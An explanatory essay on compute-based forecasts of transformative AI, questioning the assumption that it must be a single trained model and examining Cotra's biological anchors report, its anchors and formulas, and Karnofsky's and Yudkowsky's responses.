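# Must transformative AI be a single trained model? An assumption in compute-based AI forecasts

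## Background: models, agents and forecasts based on training compute

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Several well-known forecasts of when it will arrive are based on estimates of how much computation it would take to train a single AI model and the year in which a developer could afford that much. But transformative AI might not be a single model, and it is not obvious what counts as one.

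Suppose a company's AI reads the literature, writes code, runs experiments, discards the failed ones and delivers a report that would have taken a human researcher a month. The product is built around a trained model, but the model does not run continuously. Ordinary software calls it thousands of times, sending it text and receiving text back. Between calls, the software executes the code, saves notes and selects which notes to include in the next call. The product uses one model in the sense that every call goes to the same trained model. But a forecaster who credits all the research to that model, and then estimates the cost of training a model that can do a month of research, may be estimating the wrong cost, because the software did part of the work.

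### Models and training runs

The models at issue are neural networks, programs that pass their input through layers of simple connected units. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and the weights largely determine the model's output for a given input. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights using examples. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of speech recognition, where the model receives a recording, guesses the words, then gets the right answer, and repeats this millions of times.

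A training run is the computation that produces one set of weights. Researchers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. After the run, the developer can copy the file of weights at almost no cost, so the cost of training does not grow with the number of copies in use.

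Developers usually train models in stages. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine it, for instance by training it on a narrower set of data or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Bengio and colleagues class pre-training as highly compute-intensive and post-training as moderately so. They also observe that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used.

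The term "base model" has two incompatible meanings. Bengio and colleagues use it for the model that pre-training produces, before any post-training. Researchers who build agents often use it for the model inside the agent, as opposed to the software around it. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, names gpt-oss-120b as its base model, although OpenAI had already post-trained that model before releasing it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also uses the term this way, contrasting the base model with the scaffold. From here on, "base model" means the trained model that an agent calls, including any post-training.

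### Scaffolds and agents

A model alone cannot do the month of research. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, writes in its glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) that a model has "no memory between calls, and no loop". The model takes one prompt, answers and stops. It can write a request to run a program, but something else has to run the program.

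The scaffold is the ordinary software around a model that prompts it, runs its tool calls, stores its notes and controls when to call it again. *SIA* lists typical parts: fixed text that frames the task at the start of every call, code that recognises a tool request and routes it to the right program, and code that extracts the final answer from the model's response. Many people say "harness" instead. Hugging Face prefers to distinguish the two, using "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions given to the model and "harness" for the loop that runs it, but acknowledges that usage is inconsistent and that some products call everything outside the model a harness. The difference matters little for forecasting, so "scaffold" can cover both.

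An agent is a base model and its scaffold, or harness, working together on a task over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩ of a model layer M and a harness H. M can be a single model or a set M₁, …, Mₖ with different strengths and costs, perhaps one model for planning and a cheaper one for routine steps. A single agent can therefore contain more than one trained model.

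A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or divide a task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines an agent system as a set of n agents, an environment that they share, a pattern of who communicates with whom, and a policy for coordinating them. The system is single-agent if n = 1 and multi-agent if n > 1. Each agent has its own memory and its own "reasoning policy", which is typically a language model. Under this definition, a system with several agents is multi-agent whether they all run on the same weights or each runs on an unrelated set of weights.

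### The general form of a compute-based forecast

A compute-based forecast compares the computation that a capable AI would need for its training with the computation that developers can afford. Write R(Y) for the training compute required with the methods available in year Y, and A(Y) for the most that a developer could afford to put into one run in that year. The forecast is then

P(transformative AI by year Y) ≈ P( R(Y) ≤ A(Y) ).

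Each side breaks down further. Affordable compute is the money that a developer will spend, S(Y), multiplied by the number of FLOP that a unit of money buys, H(Y). The requirement falls over time as researchers find more efficient algorithms, so R(Y) equals R₀ / G(Y), where R₀ is the requirement under the methods of some starting year and G(Y) is the gain in efficiency since then. Substituting both and rearranging gives the condition

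R₀ ≤ S(Y) × H(Y) × G(Y).

A 2022 explainer by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, arranges the problem this way, with the requirement for a fixed year's methods on the left and three trends that forecasters can extrapolate on the right. The left side is much harder to estimate, so forecasters give R₀ a probability distribution, often one that spans many powers of ten. The probability for year Y is the share of that distribution that lies below the product on the right. It rises as spending grows, hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, because the product then exceeds more of the distribution. Karnofsky describes the same thing without symbols, as the point when AI labs can spend as much as the training costs.

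Because the right side is a product, doubling the budget has the same effect on the inequality as halving the price of computation or finding an algorithm that needs half as much computation. Anything that lowers R₀ by a given factor moves the date in the same way.

The "≈" assumes that if developers can afford a run, someone will carry it out and have the data for it, which may not be true. Reading the result as a probability "by" year Y also assumes that the product never decreases. The method treats computation as the main bottleneck. Epoch AI offers some support for this, noting that many successful machine learning techniques had existed for decades but became competitive only when researchers had more computation to run them on. Computation is also a convenient measure because FLOP can be counted in a way that "data" and "algorithms" cannot.

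R₀ also relies on the single-model assumption, which is that the capability being forecast sits in one set of weights produced by one training run. The 2020 biological anchors report, the best-known forecast of this kind, openly makes this assumption as a proxy, though its author Ajeya Cotra told Filan (2021) that transformative AI itself could be "a software program or set of software programs". Without the assumption, R₀ is no longer a single well-defined quantity. A smaller run may be enough if a good scaffold supplies part of the capability. If the capability takes five separately trained models, there are five compute requirements, and the forecast depends on who pays for them. A developer that trains all five must afford the total, but if five companies train one each, each company need only afford its own run, so the date depends on the largest run.

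### Three things that "one model" can mean

In the research example, "one model" might refer to one set of weights, one running copy of those weights, or one call. People switch between these meanings without noticing, which is usually harmless but not in a forecast of training compute.

In the context of a training run, a "single trained model" means one set of weights. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on how to individuate AI systems, describes a model in this sense as the abstract function that an architecture and its weights define. This function does not change as the model runs. A single model can contain several sub-networks. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, a router sends each fragment of text through only some of the sub-networks, but they all belong to one network and share its other layers.

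A running copy is the model at work on a particular conversation or task. Beckmann and Butlin explain that a copy cannot be identified with a particular machine, because successive steps of one conversation may run in different data centres and a single chip may process many conversations at once. They use "virtual instance" for the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever the hardware, and that is the useful notion of a copy here. A month of research may take more than one virtual instance. If the scaffold clears the model's context each evening and loads a page of notes the next morning, it is more natural to speak of a succession of copies, each taking over from the last.

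A call is one prompt and one response. It is the smallest unit that the scaffold handles, although the model applies its weights afresh for every word or word fragment it processes. An agent can do much more in thousands of calls than a model can do in one. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that has learned only to read a partly finished essay and write a good next sentence. It could produce a long essay by repeating that step, without ever having trained on whole essays. If research can be divided up in the same way, the training run has to teach only the short steps. Otherwise, the run may have to include the long task itself, which would take much more compute.

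The company's research AI consists of thousands of calls, a smaller number of running copies, and one set of weights. Only the weights have a training cost. The calls also cost money, but that is a cost of inference, the use of a model after training, and R₀ does not include it.

The company could then run a thousand copies of the model and have them cooperate, with some running experiments, some checking the results, and one assigning the work. These copies would ordinarily count as separate agents, since each has its own task, notes and tool calls, and together they form a multi-agent system. But they are all one trained model, and the company paid for only one training run, however many copies it started. A forecast that relies on the single-model assumption can therefore include a very large number of agents, as long as they all share the same weights.

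The number of agents can also differ from the number of training runs in more complicated cases. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that, when its owner agrees to let it improve the internet connection, starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model and sends out a cluster of small open-source agents. They are concerned with legal liability, so they ask whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen, and they think the answer should depend on whether the copies share goals. Goals are irrelevant to training compute. The assistant and its copies all run on one trained model, the other company's service runs on a second, and the open-source agents, however many there are, run on a third.

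Models fine-tuned from a common base are harder to classify. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model once, then post-trains one copy on radiological images and another on software. A strict count gives two models, because there are two sets of weights, but the total training compute is C + c₁ + c₂, where C is the shared pre-training and c₁ and c₂ are the two rounds of post-training. While C is much larger than the other terms, training both models takes hardly more compute than training either alone, and a forecaster who treats them as one makes almost no error. The error grows as developers put more compute into post-training, and could become large with fifty variants, or with a few whose post-training rivals C. For a forecast of training compute, the total compute therefore matters more than the number of sets of weights.

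Forecasters disagree about the single-model assumption. Some grant that transformative AI may not be one model but keep the single model as a stand-in because they can estimate its cost. Others prefer to forecast automation task by task, without a threshold model. Two further groups think the assumption misses a cheaper route, either through agents built around a model that could not do the work alone or through many specialised models that are transformative only together. The main reply to them is that even elaborate agents depend on a capable base model, so the cost of training one still determines how soon transformative AI arrives.

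## The "transformative model" in the 2020 biological anchors report

The single-model assumption owes much of its influence to one draft report, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra used the human brain to estimate how large a sufficiently capable AI model would have to be, and from that estimated how much computation its training would take. She wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know whether transformative AI (TAI) might plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, which no longer seems plausible according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*; current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Her method is still worth examining because the calculation relies on a single model at several separate points, some of them easy to miss.

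### A definition by effect

Cotra defines transformative AI by its potential effect on the economy. She told Filan that it would make growth ten times faster, so an economy that now doubles about every 25 years would double every two and a half. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she expressed the same threshold as growth of 20 to 30% a year, compared with 2 to 3% today. She chose a factor of ten because growth sped up roughly that much during the industrial revolution, from about 0.1% to about 1% a year. By this definition, AI systems are transformative if they would have this effect when sold freely and used wherever profitable, even if their owner in fact keeps them for military use.

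This definition doesn't specify what form the AI takes, and Cotra told Filan that the omission was deliberate. Open Philanthropy wanted a term for AI with enormous consequences that people could use without first arguing about whether it would be one unified program or something spread out like the industrial revolution, or whether it could love. But this makes the definition vague, and nobody can estimate the cost of training something specified only as making growth ten times faster.

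Cotra substitutes a narrower target whose cost she can estimate. A transformative model is one trained model that would bring about the transition if people ran many copies of it and used them everywhere. She told Filan that she did not think transformative AI would "definitely look like that" and that she and her colleagues sometimes pictured a cluster of models with similar architectures. This is the first and most visible place where "one or several" becomes "one". The simplification is less unrealistic than it might seem, because a hundred million copies of an artificial accountant might change the growth rate even though a single copy would not.

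### The virtual worker

Cotra pictures the model as a virtual human, a program that can do the range of things a remote worker does, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She told Filan that this level of capability seemed "sufficient if not quite necessary" for the model to be transformative.

The argument that such a program would be sufficient is that it could take over a large share of jobs at once, or do the hardest parts of science and engineering. Cotra describes both routes. In the first, large parts of the economy come to run at the speed of AI workers. In the second, an automated scientist speeds up research on another powerful technology by much more than ten times, and that technology then raises growth. The standard is demanding because she asks what a model trained in 2020 would need, which means the economy would have to double by about 2024.

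A transformative model does not strictly have to be a virtual human. It could be far better than people at some tasks, have gaps elsewhere, and be somewhat less capable overall. But Cotra also thinks that a model far below human level on many dimensions would not be transformative, so she does not expect the required capability to be far below a virtual human's. That judgement depends on the model working alone, because a model with serious gaps might still be enough if other models filled them.

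Cotra guesses that models trained on short tasks, with methods close to those of 2020, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable human labour. Her worked example is a customer service model that is pre-trained on internet text, fine-tuned on call transcripts, and then refined with customers' ratings. She also lists personal assistance, research assistance and fiddly factory work such as tying knots. An economy might gain a great deal from several dozen such models, each fine-tuned for its own job, but Cotra estimates the cost of one model that would be transformative by itself.

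### From one brain to one training run

The main calculation has the form

R₀ = F × H × D, with D = K × P^α.

R₀ is the training requirement under 2020 methods. F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which is three or four words for a model that reads text. P is the number of parameters, essentially the model's weights. D is the number of data points it must train on, and K and α are constants taken from theory and past training runs. H is the effective horizon, the subjective time that must pass before the model gets meaningful feedback on what it did.

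Cotra starts from a colleague's estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes a signal roughly once a second, and each signal counts as one to ten FLOP. Neurons may do complicated things internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer of them than synapses, so on this estimate their internal processing does not dominate the total.

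Cotra then adjusts her brain estimate to get one for the model. She lowers it by about a factor of ten because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, and raises it by a couple of factors of ten because human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts (she compares cameras with eyes). The result is F ≈ 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, with wide uncertainty. She assigns all of this computation to one network, without dividing it between a planner, a programmer and a checker or deducting anything for work that ordinary software around the model might do.

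Cotra estimates the number of parameters from F. She observes that typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she assumes that a transformative model would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. A model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She centres her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

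Larger models need more data, but with Cotra's central value of 0.8 for α, the data requirement grows a little more slowly than the model. The number of data points is sensitive to the constant K. A fit to language models gives about 10¹³ data points for a model of this size, while the constants in one of her worked examples (K = 1,700 and α = 0.8) give about 6 × 10¹⁴. Multiplying by F gives between about 10²⁹ and 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP for each subjective second of horizon. Her probability distributions, which include the uncertainty in every term, centre on about 10³⁰ × H.

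A bigger model therefore takes more computation to train, both because it does more computation per data point and because it needs more data points. By the formula, a model ten times larger takes 10^1.8, or about 60, times as much computation to train, which Cotra rounds to two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100). So it matters a good deal whether the capability has to be in one network. Training ten networks, each a tenth of the size and with the same horizon, would take about a sixth of the computation, but the formula doesn't establish whether they could do the job between them.

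### The horizon

Cotra is less certain about H than about any other term. She considers any value from one second to several years plausible, and training compute is proportional to H. If a model gets feedback of the same quality every hour instead of every second, training it takes 3,600 times as much compute.

A short horizon is natural for predicting the next word. Cotra worries that a transformative model may need a long one, because a model able to transform the economy "on its own" would probably have to learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a person does. Standard training is far less efficient. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 3,000 years' worth of human reading and was still less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. Cotra doubts that researchers could write a much better learning algorithm by hand, so she expects that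 training will have to produce a model with its own, faster way of learning, which researchers call meta-learning. Evolution gave animals that ability by selecting over whole generations. By analogy, it might take months or years of subjective time to tell which of two similar models is the better learner.

This argument depends largely on the words "on its own". A single model that can replace an arbitrary human worker must learn on the job, but a collection of models need not include one that does, if developers can train or fine-tune another model whenever a new kind of work comes up. Developers might not be able to do so quickly enough to make growth ten times faster, but the months-long horizon comes from requiring one finished model to handle everything.

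Cotra gives several reasons why the horizon might be shorter, and two of them relax the report's assumption of a single model. First, developers might train a model to carry out short steps of reasoning, then combine those steps in a long chain or a large search to reach a complex decision. In Cotra's account, they then train the model to imitate the result of that slow process, which puts the skill back into one set of weights. An agent could skip that last stage and leave the chain in its scaffold. Second, people might make up for the model's weaknesses while still getting so much value from it that the result might count as transformative.

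### Six anchors

Cotra is uncertain about the horizon, so she splits it into three ranges. She adds three more hypotheses, each tying the computation required for training to a different biological quantity. These are the "anchors" of the title. She weights each hypothesis by her probability that the minimum computation needed to train a transformative model is roughly what the hypothesis predicts.

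| Hypothesis | What it takes from biology | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
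| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within hours to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Requirement larger still | not estimated | 10% |

The figures for the short and long horizons are loosely rounded. The typical horizons in the three ranges are about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year, each about a thousand times the last, so 10³⁰ × H gives 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷. Epoch AI rounds the short and long figures the other way, to 10³² and 10³⁷, and also lists their weights in reverse.

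The lifetime and evolution anchors do not use the formula. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds to get 10²⁴ FLOP, then adds three orders of magnitude because human designs and training methods are less efficient. For the evolution anchor, she multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds by about 10²⁵ FLOP per second across a population of mostly tiny, worm-like ancestors. Both anchors estimate the compute for a single training run that produces one sufficient model, although neither specifies that model's size.

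Cotra also shifts probability away from the lowest compute requirements. If a transformative model had needed no more computation than AlphaStar, a 2019 system that played the video game StarCraft and cost about $1 million to train, some company would presumably have built one already. She therefore sets the probability of any requirement below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP to about zero and discounts values up to 10²⁷, which raises the lifetime anchor's median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. The absence of a transformative model trained with so little compute is weaker evidence about what people could achieve by combining several such models, because fewer developers had tried that.

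### From a requirement to a date

The lifetime, short-horizon and genome hypotheses together have 35% of the weight, and half of the medium-horizon weight brings the total to 50%. The median of the combined distribution should therefore lie near the median of the medium-horizon distribution, around 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The median date is roughly the year in which a developer could afford the equivalent of that much computation with 2020 algorithms.

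Cotra's forecast uses three trends, which Epoch AI summarizes. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen by another six orders of magnitude. Better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. Spending on the largest single training run doubles every two years from 2025 and stops at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. On these assumptions, a billion dollars in 2025 would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the three trends together have to close a gap of nearly eight orders of magnitude.

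The resulting probabilities are about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, reaching 50% in 2052. Cotra remembered that year as 2053 when she spoke to Filan, and she rounds it to 2050.

The last row of the table also relies on the single-model assumption. It covers the case where even the evolution anchor is too low, in which Cotra assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century. She calls this somewhat conservative, and to allow for breakthroughs she lowers the probability of that case from 10% in 2020 to 3% in 2100. But for the probability that remains, the calculation excludes any other route to transformative AI, such as a combination of lesser models that reaches the growth threshold in 2070.

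### Why the date could be too late or too early

Cotra lists reasons to expect transformative AI before a transformative model becomes affordable. She told Filan that developers might train several specialised models, perhaps with some conventional programming, and that these might collectively transform the economy before any single model could. A collection of AI services, an idea associated with the researcher Eric Drexler, would be one such route. Another possibility is a single "unbalanced" model, superhuman in some domains and poor in others. It might be transformative yet cheaper to train than a "balanced" model with strengths and weaknesses like a human's, which is the kind the brain anchors suit.

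Other considerations point to a later date. Developers may have the computation but lack the data or simulated environments to train on. They may run into engineering problems, such as making the model reliable enough to deploy, that emerge only when someone tries to carry out a concrete plan. Regulation or a general slump in AI research could also cause delays.

She judged that these roughly cancel at the median, so she moved it only from 2052 to 2050. But Epoch AI reports her view that the calculation gives too high a probability for the near term, when unforeseen bottlenecks matter most, and too low a probability for the distant future, by which time researchers will probably have found other paths. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible. She also told Filan that factors outside the calculation added considerable uncertainty, but less than there was inside it, where estimates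 of the training requirement span about 22 orders of magnitude.

Cotra judged that the two effects cancel, without separately estimating how much sooner a collection of models would arrive or how long data problems would delay a single one. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky reads such a forecast as a bound on the date. Cotra told the Future of Life Institute that it was conceptually an upper bound, though she treated it as a median because progress tends to be harder than forecasts of this kind suggest.

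By that interview, in October 2022, she had moved her median to about 2040, mainly because she had relaxed her requirements for what the model must be able to do. She now thought that a system might set off the transition by automating software engineering, a field with plentiful data and quick feedback. It might do so by having memorised far more than any programmer has seen, even if it learned new things less efficiently than a person. Such a system would speed up AI research, so whatever else was missing would arrive sooner. If ten years of human research remained and the system made research ten times faster, the remaining work would take one year. The revision removes much of the case for a long horizon. It also makes the model less self-sufficient, since in this scenario the first system only has to help produce the later ones.

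### Which model's completion is the date?

A transformative model has an obvious completion date, the day its training ends. If many models contribute to transformative AI, it is unclear which model's completion date a forecaster should predict. Suppose one company finishes a model in 2031 that automates most programming, a second finishes one in 2034 that designs experiments, and a third finishes one in 2036 that runs laboratory equipment. Suppose also that growth reaches the threshold only when firms use all three. The 2031 model might account for most of the effect and most of the training cost, but transformative AI would not have existed in 2031.

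Using the date when the last model arrives gives a definite answer, but perhaps an unhelpful one. The laboratory model might be small and cheap to train but delayed by a shortage of robot data, so its training cost would have almost nothing to do with the timing. Dating the economic effect itself works for any number of models, but that effect also depends on how quickly firms adopt the technology. Comparing required and affordable computation does not measure adoption speed.

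## The case for the single model as a stand-in

A forecaster can use the single-model assumption without believing it. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks the biological anchors forecast "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI in a way they almost certainly won't. He expects narrow systems to prove useful first, as they already have in translation and search. Their success would attract money and data, firms would fit different systems into different parts of the economy, and the systems would gradually take on broader parts of each job. Eventually "some combination of AIs" would automate enough of science and technology to be transformative, without a single "master run" that trains one AI on the hardest tasks.

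Karnofsky nevertheless relies heavily on the biological anchors forecast, because he uses it only to judge which probabilities someone could reasonably defend for a given date. A climate model, as he describes it, estimates every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature and combines them into one prediction. The biological anchors forecast, by contrast, omits factors that he can already identify and that will almost certainly matter, so he does not read its median as the most likely year.

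| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability in 2021 | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take an enormous amount of computation to attempt even once. By 2100 they could afford to repeat all the computation of animal evolution. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Karnofsky points out that a more pessimistic version of Cotra's calculation still gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. That version assumes that hardware efficiency doubles every 3.5 years and stops improving at 10,000 times its level at the time.

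### The cheapest route

The bound comes from a simple argument about alternatives. Suppose there are n routes to transformative AI, such as one large model, a group of specialised models, or an agent whose scaffold does part of the work. Write R₁(Y), …, Rₙ(Y) for the training compute that each route would take with the methods of year Y, and let R₁ be the cost of the single model. Developers need only one route to work, so the true requirement is

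R*(Y) = min( R₁(Y), …, Rₙ(Y) ) ≤ R₁(Y).

Whenever developers can afford the single model, they can also afford the cheapest route. It follows that

P( R*(Y) ≤ A(Y) ) ≥ P( R₁(Y) ≤ A(Y) ).

Considering another way to build transformative AI can lower the minimum compute required, but cannot raise it. If a group of specialised models would take more compute than one big model, developers can ignore that option. The argument also holds if several companies split the cost, because transformative AI still becomes affordable as soon as any one way of building it does.

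Cotra gives a version of this argument in a passage that Karnofsky quotes in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). She argues that by the time developers can afford the single-model route she costed, somebody may plausibly have reached transformative AI by that route "or any cheaper route". She applies this reasoning to both a transition spread across many technologies and a unified program built by methods unlike today's machine learning. Epoch AI similarly calls the single-model date a "soft upper bound" because training one giant model is an unusually brute-force approach.

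The more closely the other routes' costs track the single model's, the less those routes add to the chance that transformative AI is affordable. Cotra's calculation gives a 47% chance that the single model is affordable before 2050. If another route has a 20% chance and the two are independent, the chance that at least one is affordable is 1 − 0.53 × 0.80, or about 58%. If the other route is affordable only in cases where the single model is too, the chance stays at 47%. The real figure is probably nearer 47%, because expensive chips would delay every route and a task too hard for one big model may well be too hard for several small ones.

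For each anchor, Cotra assumed a broad range of "unknown unknown" paths similar in difficulty to the one she wrote down. To the extent that her probabilities already allow for those paths, a forecaster who raises the probabilities to account for other routes is counting the same possibilities twice.

### From compute to dates

So far the argument limits only the compute that transformative AI requires. To get a date, let Cᵢ be the year in which route i becomes affordable, and Bᵢ the year in which everything else it needs is ready, including data, training environments and permission to deploy. A route succeeds in the later of its two years, and transformative AI arrives when the earliest route succeeds:

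T = minᵢ max( Cᵢ, Bᵢ ).

A compute-based forecast of the single model estimates only C₁. T cannot be later than max(C₁, B₁), but it can be later than C₁. Suppose developers can afford the single model in 2045 but lack the data for it until 2055, and can afford a set of specialised models in 2035 but lack the data for those until 2050. Transformative AI then arrives in 2050, five years after the supposed upper bound, even though a much cheaper route existed. Regulation or slow adoption could also delay every route at once, in which case having more routes would not prevent the delay.

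Karnofsky accepts this, and adds that some tasks may not be learnable even with huge amounts of trial and error. He therefore chooses dates far enough away that developers will probably have dealt with the other obstacles. In 2021, 2060 was about 40 years away, roughly as long as had passed since Apple released the IIe computer. That seems a reasonable allowance, but it is a judgement about research and business that does not use the inequality.

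He treats the bound as soft in his own estimates. He would normally translate "mildly surprised if it didn't happen" as 60 to 65%, but he lowers this to 50% for 2060 because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof. For 2100 he gives about 67%, while Cotra's calculation gives 78%. He could not consistently go that low if he accepted 78% as a strict lower bound on the probability.

Cotra thinks the calculation's estimates are too high for near dates and too low for distant ones. This also fits the formula, because the obstacles behind Bᵢ matter most at first and alternative routes matter more later.

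### Whether the single-model route would work

R₁ is an upper limit only if spending that much compute would produce a transformative model. Cotra states this condition herself, saying that her probabilities are underestimates if the "big model path" is possible at all and she has estimated its compute requirements correctly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and one of the report's harshest critics, thought the condition was probably false. Karnofsky quotes him as expecting a scaled-up GPT model, trained with the methods of the time, to plateau not far above GPT-3's level. He also doubted that Cotra's parameters would apply to the first successful design, which might include a major component that isn't a neural network. He compared her estimate with that of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used an estimate of one brain's computing power to forecast human-level AI between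 2010 and 2020. Karnofsky considers Moravec's forecast impressive compared with the common view that such AI was nowhere close, but it failed as an upper bound because 2020 passed without human-level AI.

Karnofsky replied that he did not expect the exact GPT architecture to work, but that "something not too far off would be a strong contender". Events since then have favoured him. Astral Codex Ten observed in February 2026 that progress since 2020 had come from more computation, that the scaling laws had mostly held, and that no new paradigm had displaced deep learning. This is good evidence that scaling up single models can take them well past GPT-3, but weaker evidence about how much computation a transformative model would need, because a trend can hold for years without showing the point at which a model becomes transformative. Some of the improvement since 2024 has also come from letting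 models compute for longer when people use them, which Cotra's estimate of training compute did not include.

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* (2023) tries to make the bound less dependent on any particular kind of model. It assumes that compute will be the main bottleneck and that AI labs will not be much less efficient than nature at turning compute into intelligence. Labs should then reach human-level AI by the time they have as much compute as nature used to produce human brains. It is hard to decide how much that was. One brain's development takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, which developers could already afford in 2023. Repeating part of evolution takes 10³¹ to 10⁴³ FLOP, depending on how many generations and individuals one includes. Those figures cover only the brains, and a lab rerunning evolution would also have to simulate a world for the animals.

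### How early the change could come

Even a sound upper bound does little to help someone who needs to know how soon to prepare. With a 50% chance by 2060, most of that probability could fall before 2035 or after 2050.

Cotra told Filan that she and her colleagues were mainly trying to get the "left tail" right, meaning the probability that transformative AI comes soon. A chance in the tens of percent within 10 to 20 years would justify spending more on AI risk and betting on particular institutions and model architectures. If there had been no plausible story in which transformative AI arrived within 30 years, slower work, such as outreach to high school students, would have looked better.

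The calculation is least stable for the near term. When Cotra gave all six hypotheses equal weight as a check, the probability of transformative AI within 30 years hardly changed, but she conceded that the probabilities for five and ten years were quite different. A neglected cheaper route could also matter most in the near term, because it might raise a 5% chance to 15%, while a probability already near 80% has little room to rise.

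Karnofsky accordingly wants the forecast to persuade people whose instinct is that transformative AI is nowhere close and that they can ignore it. He writes that the forecast offers no positive argument for changing the mind of someone who expects transformative AI soon on other grounds.

### Errors inside and outside the calculation

Cotra has a further defence that does not depend on the calculation being a bound. She judges that errors from outside the calculation are probably smaller than the 22 orders of magnitude of uncertainty inside it. For example, if a group of specialised models could do the job with a hundredth of the compute, that would lower the requirement by only two orders of magnitude, compared with 22 of uncertainty.

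This is a fair reason to settle other questions first, but the assumption can still bias the forecast, and wide error bars do not correct a bias. If dropping the assumption lowers every estimate of the requirement by a factor of 100, the median falls by the same factor while the distribution stays as wide as before. The comparison also depends on how uncertain the forecaster is to begin with. Within the medium-horizon hypothesis, the horizon varies by only three orders of magnitude, so someone confident in that hypothesis could not so easily dismiss a reduction of two orders of magnitude.

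Cotra's ranking of the errors has held up in one respect. According to Astral Codex Ten, the error that most affected her forecast date was in an input to the calculation, the rate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms became about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the real figure was about 3. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to project that effective compute (computation adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms) would grow 3.6 times a year, when it actually grew 10.7 times. That difference of about a factor of three each year compounds to a factor of roughly 50,000 over a decade.

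Her forecast allowed for 22 orders of magnitude of uncertainty in the training requirement, but it mistakenly treated algorithmic progress and hardware prices as fixed trends with no uncertainty. It therefore gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast. The single-model assumption cannot yet be checked in a comparable way, because transformative AI has not arrived by any route.

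### Changing the inputs

When Cotra posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she said that she had concentrated on the framework's structure and that the numbers were "very much in flux". In a comment under the post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that the framework hardly assumes anything. He argued that someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck could still use it by putting much more probability on very high requirements and replacing the trend in algorithms with a trend in data gathering. He therefore objected to averaging the framework with other models, and thought everyone's forecast should be a variation on it. He also compared it to a climate model, which Karnofsky had said it did not resemble.

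On this view, the forecast can easily accommodate the single-model objection. A forecaster who expects several models that each take little compute to train to be enough can shift the distribution of R₀ down and rerun the calculation.

If every input is adjustable, however, the framework implies little more than that transformative AI will arrive once developers can afford what it takes, which is compatible with almost any date. Karnofsky's median was about 40 years away, but he knew several people who had drawn medians of 15 years or less from the same report. Yudkowsky suspected that "tunable underdetermined parameters" had let the report arrive at 30 years, which an old joke holds is the answer every AI forecast gives. Karnofsky disputes that past forecasts fit the joke so closely, but he agrees that the framework does not automatically lead to one answer.

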